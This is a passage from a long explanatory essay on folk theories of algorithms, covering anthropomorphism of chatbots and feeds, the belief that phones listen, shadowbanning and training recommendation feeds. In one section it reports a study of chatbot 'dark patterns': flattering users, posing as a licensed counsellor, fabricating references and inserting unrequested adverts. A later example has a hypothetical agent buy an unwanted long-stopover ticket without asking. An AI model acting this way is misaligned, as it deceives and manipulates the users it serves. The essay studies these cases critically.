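The first reason is that knowledge about people comes easily to mind and seems to apply to algorithms. Everyone knows what it is like to want something, but few people know what a ranking model does, so a human explanation is easier to think of. Engineers can draw on technical explanations, but some engineers in the Costa Rican study of Spotify still personified the service.

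The second condition is a motive to understand and predict what the system will do, and the third is a desire for company. The three conditions suggest that people will humanise some systems much more than others. A chatbot replies in sentences, which brings to mind what people know about humans, and it can also serve as company. A video feed does less of both. But someone who earns a living from a feed has an unusually strong motive to predict it, so the theory predicts more humanising among video creators than among casual viewers.

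People also differ in how strongly they tend to anthropomorphise. *Who Sees Human?* presents a measure of this tendency, which is stable over time. The measure predicts how much moral concern people show for an agent, how much responsibility they give it, and how much they trust it. Two people who see identical output may therefore differ in how much they trust it for reasons that have little to do with the system.

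### Being polite to a computer

People can also treat a machine socially without believing that it resembles a person. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued in the 1990s that people respond to computers much as they respond to each other, for example by being polite to them. In one of Nass's experiments, people rated a computer they had just used more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different one.

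Researchers who follow the "computers are social actors" approach think that people respond socially to computers out of habit, which social cues trigger automatically. This differs from anthropomorphism, in which people really do attribute human features to the machine. Someone who thanks a chatbot may simply be following a habit. It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Some later work suggests that it depends on the technology being new, while other work suggests that it grows with repeated use.

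Research on mind perception examines which mental capacities people attribute to others. Janet Pauketat and colleagues review this work in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* and note that psychologists have found one, two or three dimensions of mind perception. The best-known model has two, agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling). People link agency to moral responsibility, and experience to whether a thing deserves moral concern. They generally see less mind in AI systems than in living creatures.

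The word "want" can imply agency or experience. "The feed wants me to keep scrolling" may mean only that the feed reliably steers people towards more scrolling, which is a claim about agency. It could also mean that something inside the feed craves attention, which is a claim about experience. Probably few people who say it mean the second, but they may not have decided which they mean.

### Whose intention is it?

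People also attribute the intention to different kinds of character. Wu, Pedersen and Salehi (2019) found that YouTube creators gave the site's algorithm human characteristics to explain its behaviour. They identified three of these "algorithmic personas": a talent agent, who promotes a creator's work; a gatekeeper, who decides who gets in; and a drug dealer, who keeps the customers hooked. Each persona suggests a different way to deal with the algorithm, since a creator might try to impress an agent but would have to get past a gatekeeper.

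The middle-aged YouTube viewers in the study by Alvarado and colleagues sometimes attributed intentions to the company rather than the algorithm. Chatbot users attribute them to both the chatbot and the company, as Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a study of "dark patterns", their term for ways in which a chatbot's replies manipulate or deceive its user. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, and showed each of them 11 short scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario came with one manipulative and one neutral reply, and the researchers asked whether anything in either felt manipulative or deceptive.

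In one scenario, the chatbot guessed the user's IQ and praised them heavily. Some participants took the flattery as the system's attempt to persuade them. Others said the chatbot was merely predicting text. A third group agreed that it had no inner life but still described its replies as if it cared, wished for something or felt disappointed. Shi and colleagues do not report the size of each group. They also give inconsistent figures for how many of the 34 participants found the praise manipulative, stating 17 in one passage and implying 25 in another. Either way, the manipulation was less obvious than an unrequested advertisement, which 31 participants noticed.

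People who saw flattery as persuasion reacted to it in different ways. One man complained that a chatbot ought to tell you when your question is bad, while another participant thought flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Shi and colleagues suggest that people who think a chatbot is trying to persuade them may lower their defences, as they would with a friendly person, and that people who think it has no mind may overlook the manipulation. Their interviews were not designed to test this, and noticing that someone is trying to persuade you can just as easily put you on guard.

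Who participants blamed depended on what the chatbot had done. When it posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company and 8 blamed the model. When it produced academic references that were probably fabricated, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. A false licence looks like a company's decision, while a false reference looks like a software fault. A few participants blamed the user, and some could not say who was at fault. In earlier research on ordinary websites, users overwhelmingly blamed the business, because somebody had plainly designed the misleading buttons. Experiments have directly tested the separate question of how people assign blame when an AI agent makes a mistake.

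### Autonomy frightens people, and feeling earns sympathy

So far the evidence concerns what people say about systems they know. To learn whether such beliefs have effects, researchers have to change the belief and keep everything else the same. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments that did this, each with hypotheses registered in advance. In total, 2,702 American adults read about a fictional AI assistant named Corion.

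In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion was autonomous: it could turn itself on, and when a cool breeze came into the room it stopped doing maths and decided to read about wind and heat instead. Others read that it could do none of this. In the second, participants read either that Corion felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze or that it felt nothing. The third and fourth combined the two descriptions, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. All participants also read about Corion's working day, in which its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They then rated how much mind Corion had, how people should treat AI systems in general, how harmful AI might be and whether governments should ban certain kinds of advanced AI.

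The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The figures for the fourth and largest experiment are approximate conversions from its published test statistics.

| Outcome | Autonomy (experiment 1) | Sentience (experiment 2) | Autonomy (experiment 4) | Sentience (experiment 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
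| Mind seen in Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (borderline) | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.11 | no clear effect |
| Support for bans | no clear effect | 0.30 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The clearest result is that sentience leads people to see much more mind in a system than autonomy does. Sentience also increased moral consideration more than autonomy did in the two combined experiments, though only slightly in the fourth. In the separate experiments, autonomy had the larger effect on moral consideration. The finding that autonomy is more threatening also depends on the combined experiments. In the second experiment, where participants read only about sentience, it raised the sense of threat about as much as autonomy had in the first.

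One explanation is that people assume a machine that feels must also act for itself. In the second experiment, the sentient Corion seemed far more autonomous than the unfeeling one (d = 1.64), though the description did not say that it was. In the third and fourth experiments, where the text stated separately whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer made AI seem more threatening. Autonomy still did, but the effect was small (about 0.24 in the third and 0.11 in the fourth).

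Views on policy hardly changed. Autonomy never affected support for bans. Sentience raised it in the second experiment, lowered it slightly in the third and had no effect in the fourth. People who expected more harm from AI tended to favour bans, but leading them to expect slightly more harm did not increase their support. A story about one assistant may be too little to change someone's views on policy.

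Corion is fictional, and readers judged it from only a page or so. The researchers acknowledge that people may react differently to systems they actually use.

### Do human-like words make the difference?

Writers often say that an AI system "thinks", "decides" or "learns", and critics worry that these words alone lead readers to credit it with too much. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing real articles. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Another pair described recommendation systems, the software behind many feeds, either as "smart engines" that make predictions or as sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions.

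Each participant read seven or eight pages in one version and, before and after reading, answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The final sample of 815 included 97 people who instead read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so they could find evidence for "no difference" as well as against it.

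With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plain wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. By contrast, participants who read about catastrophic dangers thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident in safety testing. Reading can therefore change opinions in one sitting, but the choice of verbs did not. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure to human-like wording might still have an effect. They also asked about AI's consequences, not whether readers believed that AI systems have intentions or feelings.

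For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 American adults in late 2024 to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos shared an introduction, a narrator and a conclusion, but one presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as possible social companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

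People who watched the companion video gave language models an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own. But their average rating for emotional capacities was still near the bottom of the scale, so the video convinced few people that language models have feelings.

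Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in August 2025 with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. The videos barely affected how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video accepted 57% of the answers in which Theta contradicted itself, compared with 62% across all participants. After using Theta's answers, people who had seen the companion or tool video also credited language models with less cognitive ability, which partly undid the effect of the videos.

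The two studies are compatible. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of articles but kept the content the same, while the companion video made a different claim about what language models are. The comparison suggests that what people hear about a system matters more than whether the writer uses "thinks" or "processes", but it does not prove this, because the studies also measured different things.

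### Is it a mistake to say so?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is often reasonable to say that a machine wants something. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the causes, for instance by tracing the current through a thermostat's wiring. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing does what its makers built it to do, so the thermostat will switch the furnace on when the room falls below the setting. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals, so one says that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer.

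The intentional stance adds nothing to the design stance for a thermostat, but it does for a chess computer, Dennett's standard example. Nobody can predict the computer's next move by following the electricity or reading the program line by line, but a player who assumes that it wants to win can often guess the move. For Dennett, treating a system as having goals is justified if it reliably predicts the system's behaviour, and there is no further hidden fact about whether the system "really" has them. Heider and Simmel likewise used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own account of the film, because a purely geometrical one "would be too complicated and too difficult to understand".

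Hou and colleagues summarise the objections to describing algorithms as if they had minds. The linguist Emily Bender criticised the use of "hallucination" for a language model's false statements because it suggests that the model perceives things. Others argue that such language leads people to overestimate what a system can do, and that this influences serious decisions, such as whether the police should use facial recognition. Some worry most about children, older people and people who are ill, who may come to trust or depend on a system that seems to care.

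Dennett addresses when saying that an algorithm wants something helps predict its behavior, while the critics address what else people conclude once they accept that description. Both could be right, and how far each is right depends on the system.

In the invented feed from earlier, a reply counts for ten times as much as a like. A user who says "it wants quarrels" will predict that the feed promotes the provocative remark about parking but not the friendly question about soup, while a user who says "it wants replies" will predict that it promotes both. The intentional stance therefore works on this feed if the user picks the right goal.

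Treating a feed as if it wants something leads to wrong predictions when the user assumes that it also listens. If the user answers the parking remark with "stop showing me this", a person who wanted their attention would take the hint. The feed's software would record a reply and might well raise its estimate that this user will reply to such posts, which would bring up more of them. Someone who thinks of the feed as a weighted sum would expect this. Saying that the feed wants something also leaves out whoever chose the weights. If the company cut the weight of a reply from ten to one, the feed would stop favouring quarrels at once and would do nothing to resist the change. The critics therefore have the better case on feeds, although users who cannot see the weights may have no better way of guessing what a feed will show.

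An AI agent suits Dennett's argument much better. Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, and the first airline's site is down. The user has no rule to consult for this case, but anyone who assumes the agent is trying to book the flight will expect it to try another site. This prediction is useful, and the user has no practical way to make it from the physical or design stance.

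Saying that an algorithm wants something causes trouble when people assume that it also wants what they want. A human assistant who wanted to help would probably ask before buying a ticket with a 19-hour stopover. An agent looking for the cheapest fare may just buy it, since nothing in the request ruled it out. Users can predict the agent's behavior well by assuming that it is trying to book the cheapest flight, but assuming that it wants what they want is much riskier, although the two sound alike. If the agent then writes that it is terribly sorry, the user learns little about whether it feels anything, but doesn't need to know that to predict what it will do next.

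The Corion experiments show how easily people attribute feelings to an agent described as having goals, so the critics are right to worry. The first experiment described only Corion's independence and goals, yet people who read about the autonomous version thought it much more capable of feeling than people who read about the other version did (d = 1.30). In the third and fourth experiments, every reader also learned whether Corion could feel, and the effect fell to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Telling people plainly that an agent has goals but no feelings seems to prevent most of the confusion.

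## Why do people believe their phones listen to them?

Many people who see an advert for something they have just talked about conclude that their phone overheard them. This folk theory assumes that some company is listening on purpose. Researchers call the suspected practice electronic eavesdropping.

### How common is the belief?

In spring 2023, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues surveyed 886 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland for *My phone must be listening!* (2025). They asked whether respondents had ever received an advert related to an offline conversation, and how they thought this worked, before showing them a list of explanations and asking how likely each one was.

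| | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had received such an advert | 78% | 67% | 53% |
| Of these, explained it in their own words by listening | 47% | 20% | 28% |
| Of everyone, rated listening at least somewhat likely | 72% | 56% | 57% |

The second row is probably too low, because many respondents told a story ("I talked about x and then I saw a message about x") without saying what they thought had happened. Many people evidently found several explanations plausible, so the third row doesn't mean that most had settled on listening. American respondents gave listening an average rating of 4.69, lower than the explanations that the advert was based on their earlier online activity (4.98) and that the conversation had made them notice it more (5.04).

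In surveys, fewer people say their phones listen to them when asked for a cause than when asked what is likely. In a June 2021 YouGov poll reported by VideoWeek, two-thirds of British adults remembered such an advert, and 34% of those, or about 23% of all British adults, blamed a listening device.

More people may be noticing adverts for things they have only spoken about. According to The Hans India's *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads Triggered*, 67% of Indians who answered a LocalCircles survey in January 2026 had done so, up from 53% four years earlier. People who notice such adverts don't necessarily believe that their phones listened.

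### What people offer as evidence

Some of Segijn and colleagues' respondents suspected their phones of listening because, they said, adverts matched their conversations too often to be a coincidence. Others had talked about an obscure product, had seen the advert two minutes later, or were sure they had never searched for it.

The ratings fit these reasons. People thought listening was more likely if they had seen such adverts more often, or sooner after the conversation. These correlations were modest in all three countries, between 0.18 and 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's confidence with technology made no difference. The strongest predictor was conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to believe in hidden plots, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.38. But one of the five statements used to measure it was that organisations "closely monitor all citizens", which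 overlaps with the belief that phones listen.

Segijn and colleagues warn that a single survey cannot show which came first. Seeing many of these adverts may convince people that their phone is listening, but people who already believe it may also be quicker to connect an advert with something they said.

### What tests have found

The largest test was *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), by a team based mainly at Northeastern University. The team collected 17,260 Android apps, examined their code and found that 43.8% asked for permission to use the microphone. The researchers then ran 9,100 apps, mostly ones that asked for the camera or microphone, on ten real phones. Software made 5,000 random taps and other inputs in each app while the researchers intercepted everything the app sent over the internet, including encrypted traffic, and searched it for sound, pictures and video.

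The researchers found no app that sent audio, but they did find apps that sent other data without clearly telling the user. The delivery app GoPuff started recording its own screen as soon as someone opened it, and sent the video to Appsee, an analytics company. The video could include details the user typed, such as a ZIP code. Android required no permission for this kind of recording. GoPuff removed Appsee's software after the researchers reported the recording.

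The test could have missed some kinds of listening:

- **Text.** An app could turn speech into text on the phone and send only the text. Two voice assistants that the researchers tried, Hound and Robin, did exactly that, openly. The researchers also checked every transfer of 100 kilobytes or more by hand, but an hour of conversation takes up only about 50 kilobytes as text.
- **Disguised data.** An app could scramble a recording before sending it.
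- **Hidden features.** Random taps cannot log in to an account, so the test did not reach features that require one.
- **Other software.** The researchers did not examine what apps do in the background, and they tested no iPhones.

The study also measured what apps sent, not which adverts people saw. In 2019 the security company Wandera checked the adverts too. It played pet food adverts to an iPhone and an Android phone for half an hour a day over three days, and kept identical phones in a silent room. The phones that had heard the adverts showed no pet food adverts and no notable rise in data use. The test was very small, but it included iPhones and would have caught listening by text transcript if that listening had led to adverts.

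Tests can't rule out that some app has listened at some point, but most believers think that phones listen routinely, and routine listening should be fairly easy to detect. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has argued against the belief for years, points out that nobody has yet produced an experiment that shows it happening.

### How an advert can match a conversation without a microphone

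Advertisers can often predict what people will talk about from their behaviour. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) gives the example of someone who often visits websites about cars and football. Advertising companies may profile this person as a male sports enthusiast. If he then books a flight to Amsterdam, he may see adverts for tickets to watch Ajax, the local football club. He may well have mentioned Ajax to a friend that week, but his browsing and booking were enough for the advertiser to choose the advert.

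Data about other people can have the same effect. Some apps in the Northeastern study sent out lists of nearby Wi-Fi networks and their signal strengths, which a company can use to locate a phone without GPS. Two phones that report the same networks every night probably belong to people who live together. A company can also learn whom someone knows from an app that uploads their contacts. Suppose Ana searches for tents and then tells her flatmate Ben about them over dinner. If an advertising company has linked their phones, it may show Ben a tent advert too. Ben never searched for a tent, so he thinks the microphone is the only possible explanation.

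Sometimes the conversation and the advert have the same cause. In a heatwave, people complain about the heat and shops advertise fans. The advert may also cause the conversation. Ben might scroll past a tent advert without noticing it, bring up camping at dinner, and then notice the next one because he has just been talking about tents. Psychologists call this last effect priming.

Even without any of this, coincidence would produce many matches. Suppose a person sees 100 adverts a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something they have just said. Over 30 days they see 3,000 adverts. The chance that none of them matches is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%, so:

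chance of at least one match = 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

On average this person would see three matches a month, and the chance of at least two is about 80%. They are likely to remember the matches and forget the other 2,997 or so adverts. Advertising based on their interests would produce more matches, since people also talk about their interests. If it made each advert five times as likely to match, they would see about 15 matches a month.

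Coincidence can also explain matches for obscure products. If the chance of a match is 1 in 10,000, a person has about a 26% chance of seeing one in a month. Among a hundred friends, about 26 would see a match they could tell the others about, while the rest would have no reason to bring up the subject.

The invented odds are probably more generous than necessary. Americans in Segijn and colleagues' survey who had received such adverts typically remembered about four or five from the past year. Someone who sees 100 adverts a day sees 36,500 a year, so odds of about 1 in 8,000 would be enough to produce that many by chance.

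### Why the belief is not unreasonable

Although the evidence is against the belief, people have had good reasons to suspect their phones. One is that a company claimed to listen through them. 404 Media's *Marketing Company Claims That It Actually Is Listening to Your Phone* described "Active Listening", a service offered by Cox Media Group, a large American media company. Cox's marketing material told businesses that they could reach customers who were discussing their needs aloud, and added, "it's not a Black Mirror episode". In 2024, 404 Media published the company's slides in *Here's the Pitch Deck for 'Active Listening' Ad Targeting*. The slides named Facebook, Google, Amazon and Bing as partners, and Google dropped Cox from its partner programme.

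In May 2026 the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox and two smaller firms had instead resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total. According to PPC Land, they neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the orders became final on 26 August 2026 and last for 20 years. The FTC added that the service would also have been illegal if it had worked as advertised, because it would have collected people's voice data without proper consent.

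Willison suggests that Cox's marketing team exploited the already widespread belief that phones listen to people. If so, the folk theory helped to sell a fake product, because the small businesses that bought it also found the theory plausible. News of the sale then gave other people a reason to believe the theory.

A second reason is that voice assistants do sometimes record people by accident. An assistant constantly monitors sound for a trigger phrase such as "Hey Google" and is supposed to start recording only when it detects one, but it sometimes mistakes other speech for the phrase (a "false accept"). In a class action, users accused Google of illegally recording private conversations in this way and using them to target adverts. Google agreed to pay $68 million but denied wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*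 (2026). Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement over Siri in December 2024.

The Google settlement received final approval in October 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $22.7 million goes to the lawyers and that 1.49 million claimants will receive between $2 and $56 each. The settlement doesn't establish whether the recordings ever affected an advert, and an assistant that mishears its trigger phrase is different from one that records all day. But people could easily take the payments as proof that phones listen in order to sell things.

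A third reason is that some companies now openly use what people say to their devices for advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. The policy initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Someone who asks Meta's assistant aloud about hiking boots and later sees an advert for boots may be right that their words led to it. The policy covers only what people say to the assistant, but a user who also talked about boots with a friend may not remember which conversation came before the advert.

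### What people do when they feel listened to

Believing that their phones listen to them may change what people do, whether or not the belief is true. Researchers often predict a "chilling effect", in which people avoid doing something lawful because they think someone is watching. Segijn and colleagues suggest that people might speak less freely near their phones, trust technology less or become cynical about privacy. Their survey did not measure any of these effects.

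The best evidence of self-censorship concerns government surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared readership of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the news. It fell suddenly, by at least a fifth. Penney measured behaviour rather than asking people about it, but people may fear the police much more than they fear advertisers.

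Evidence on listening devices is weaker. *What's up with Privacy?* (Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati, 2017) surveyed 51 American students, 45 of them men, who had used smart speakers, almost all Amazon Echos. About 69% had privacy concerns, and students who muted the microphone gave privacy as one of their main reasons. Concern was higher when the researchers asked again after telling the students that the speaker is always listening for its trigger phrase, but asking straight after a warning probably encouraged some students to sound more worried.

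Manikonda and colleagues also collected more than 37,000 online reviews of the Echo and Google Home. Complaints about privacy became more common around December 2016, when the press reported that the authorities in an Arkansas murder case wanted recordings from an Echo. One reviewer wrote, "I returned my Echo because of privacy concerns." But reviews were positive overall, and even some people who gave four stars complained about the constant listening. Most of these users seem to have put up with something that bothered them, much as some Costa Rican listeners accepted being watched by Spotify.

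Willison worries that people who think companies get away with secret recording may decide that nothing can be done and stop paying attention to real threats to their privacy. This is plausible, but it is Willison's opinion and not a measured effect.

The belief may also lead people to protect themselves in the wrong way. Someone who thinks their phone is listening will probably switch off microphone access, but advertisers can still use their browsing history, location data and contacts. Switching off the microphone would not have stopped GoPuff's screen recordings either. People with the more accurate theory have a reason to change their advertising and location settings instead.

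Explaining this to people may not be enough to change their minds. *More Than Just Data*, by Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues, surveyed 35 people, 63% of whom thought that advertisers use audio to target them, and found that technical and legal explanations had only a limited effect. A believer could instead test the belief by switching off microphone access for every app for a month and counting the matching adverts. On the invented odds above, about three would still appear, but someone who already distrusts their phone could take those as evidence that it ignores its settings.

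## How often are users right?

The evidence is against the belief that phones choose adverts by listening, but some other folk theories are better supported. Researchers can check a theory against published code, leaked documents, company statements, and audits in which outsiders give a system known inputs and record the outputs.

The most common beliefs about feeds are roughly right. Many Facebook users thought that likes and comments determined what people saw, and the code that X has published does score posts by predicted likes and replies. Users are wrong about how much each signal counts, which they cannot see. In the code Twitter released in 2023, a small chance that someone would reply to a post could outweigh a much larger chance that they would like it.

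### The shadowbanning dispute

In the original shadowbans, web forum moderators in the early 2000s hid troublemakers' posts from everyone but the troublemakers. According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* (Nicholas, 2022), people now use the word for any way a platform hides posts or reduces their reach without telling the user.

Many groups have accused platforms of shadowbanning them. Republican politicians accused Twitter in 2018, after its search bar stopped suggesting the usernames of several prominent Republicans. Black Lives Matter activists accused TikTok in 2020, when their videos began to appear much less often on For You pages. Sex workers have accused most of the large platforms. In a survey Nicholas ran for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, nearly one in ten US social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them, most often for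 their views on politics or social issues.

Twitter and TikTok blamed technical faults. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, went further in 2020 and said, "Shadowbanning is not a thing." The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* points out that platforms usually deny shadowbanning in its original sense, but most will admit to reducing the visibility of some posts. A denial can therefore be literally true and still mislead a user who takes the word to mean reduced visibility.

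Several companies had announced such policies before Mosseri spoke. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) traces them through the companies' own documents. Facebook and Instagram announced in May 2018 that they would reduce the spread of posts that broke no rule but were misleading or sensational. In January 2019, YouTube promised to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those claiming that the earth is flat. Mark Zuckerberg argued that people engage more with posts the closer they come to the limit of what Facebook allows, so the company had to penalise such posts to stop rewarding them. Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok adopted similar policies but publicised them less.

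Other evidence came out against the companies' wishes. In 2020 The Intercept published internal TikTok rules, in use until at least late 2019, that required moderators to keep certain videos out of For You feeds. The grounds included "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles" and slums in the background. TikTok says it has retired these rules. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) recounts journalists' reports of internal mechanisms at Twitter and Facebook that reduced the visibility of some content without notice.

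Kelley Cotter's *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, which takes its title from Mosseri's remark, studies Instagram influencers through 17 interviews and their online discussions. People tend to assume that a company knows its own algorithm best. Cotter argues that platforms can exploit this assumption to make users doubt what they have learned from experience and to make their criticism look baseless. Cotter calls this "black box gaslighting".

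Instagram's record supports Cotter's argument. In 2019, a year before Mosseri's denial, the company apologised to pole dancers for hiding posts under their most popular hashtags, which it said was an error. But a company would also deny a ban that had never happened. The argument gives users a reason to put little weight on denials, but it doesn't show that any particular user's suspicion is correct.

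Since 2023, Instagram has used a feature called Account Status to tell creators whether their posts are ineligible for recommendation to people who do not follow them. This confirms part of the creators' theory, that Instagram limits the reach of some posts. LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) reports a survey of 100 pole dancers by the researcher Carolina Are. Of these, 65% said the notifications had not improved their experience, and 72% said the same of the right to appeal. They complained that Instagram did not explain why it had demoted a post or how to avoid it next time.

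### Is a particular user right?

Platforms do reduce the reach of some posts, but users have a much harder time knowing whether this has happened to them. For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), French researchers used software to check more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for signs of shadowbanning, such as missing search results. Nicholas reports that they found restrictions on nearly one account in 40. In Nicholas's survey, one American Twitter user in 25 believed Twitter had shadowbanned them.

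Based on these two figures, three in eight of the suspicious users would be wrong even if every restricted account belonged to someone who suspected it. This estimate is rough because the French figure covers a single period and only the restrictions that outsiders could detect, while users may have been thinking of an earlier restriction. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots.

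Users most often diagnose a shadowban from a drop in likes, comments or views. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show that view counts can be badly misleading, even in large numbers. In April 2026 they followed 67 accounts that took opposing sides on American immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. They recorded the views and reactions on 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 readings.

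Treating each hourly reading of a video as separate evidence made TikTok seem to be suppressing one side. By that analysis, chance would almost never produce a gap as large as the one between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos (p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷). But hourly readings of the same video are nearly identical, so this is like interviewing one person 99 times and reporting 99 opinions. Ibrahim and Girmay confirmed the problem by assigning the accounts to sides at random, which should leave no real difference between them. The same method still found a statistically significant gap 95% of the time.

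The gap disappeared when each account was given a single value. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means neither side tends to get more views per follower, the differences were 0.08 or less on every topic. Account size and language had also distorted the first comparison. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one and posted mostly in Arabic, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower.

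The immigration accounts posted too little on the topic to support a conclusion, and on the other two topics the study could rule out only differences larger than about 0.5. Because it compared two sides, it would also have missed demotion that affected both equally or that targeted a few individual posts. But it does show that a creator who compares their view counts with a rival's has very weak evidence of a shadowban.

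Ibrahim and Girmay did find that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than those on the other side. A creator with an unusually engaged audience might expect more views than they get, and suspect the platform.

### Can users train a feed?

Many people believe they can teach a feed what to show them. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing photos and videos. Users deliberately clicked on posts to get more like them and swiped quickly past posts they disliked, expecting the feed to adjust.

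Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this with software-controlled TikTok accounts. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 results, and then scrolled through 200 videos on its For You page, watching only those on its topic. Cooking and betting videos soon made up 44.5% of their accounts' feeds, and fitness videos 38%. In the feeds of accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% and each of the other two topics 1.5%.

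The researchers then copied the trained accounts by replaying their viewing history to TikTok, so that they could treat identical accounts differently. In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching cooking videos and 16% for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that marked them "Not Interested", it was 4.75%, about as little as for an untrained account. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button reduced the videos more than skipping did in ten and made no clear difference in the other five.

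Finally, some accounts went back to watching the topic they had rejected. The table shows how often they then received significantly more of it than accounts that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

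Users are right that they can train TikTok, but the training continues even when they want it to stop. Someone who has told TikTok to stop showing betting videos, and then watches a few in a weak moment, may be teaching it to show more of them.

People who have struggled with unwanted videos give a bleaker account. For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users and coined the term "algorithmic persistence" for unwanted content that keeps appearing despite a user's best efforts to stop it. One participant had been shown videos about antibiotics ever since a friend borrowed their phone to search for a health problem. Another said a single search could shape their feed for five weeks. Others blamed unwanted videos on what their friends watched, or on a video that had kept looping after they put the phone down. One gave up trying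 to remove videos about perfect lifestyles and deleted the app.

These reports may be consistent with the audit. Vera and Ghosh recruited people who were actively trying to avoid something on TikTok, so they were likely to hear about failures. Nine of the 14 relied on scrolling away quickly, which was the weaker signal in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, and only two used the "Not Interested" button, which TikTok hides in a menu. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts also rejected every video on the topic for 200 consecutive videos, and few people are that consistent. The audit also did not test the theory about searches, because the researchers could copy an account's For You viewing but not its searches. They acknowledge that a drop can be statistically significant and still fall short of what a user expects.

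YouTube's controls also work better than many people think, but only on the homepage. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), simulated users each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then tried one method of removing such videos from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" on the homepage worked best, removing an average of 88% of the recommendations on the topic. No method made much difference to the suggestions that appear beside a video while it plays.

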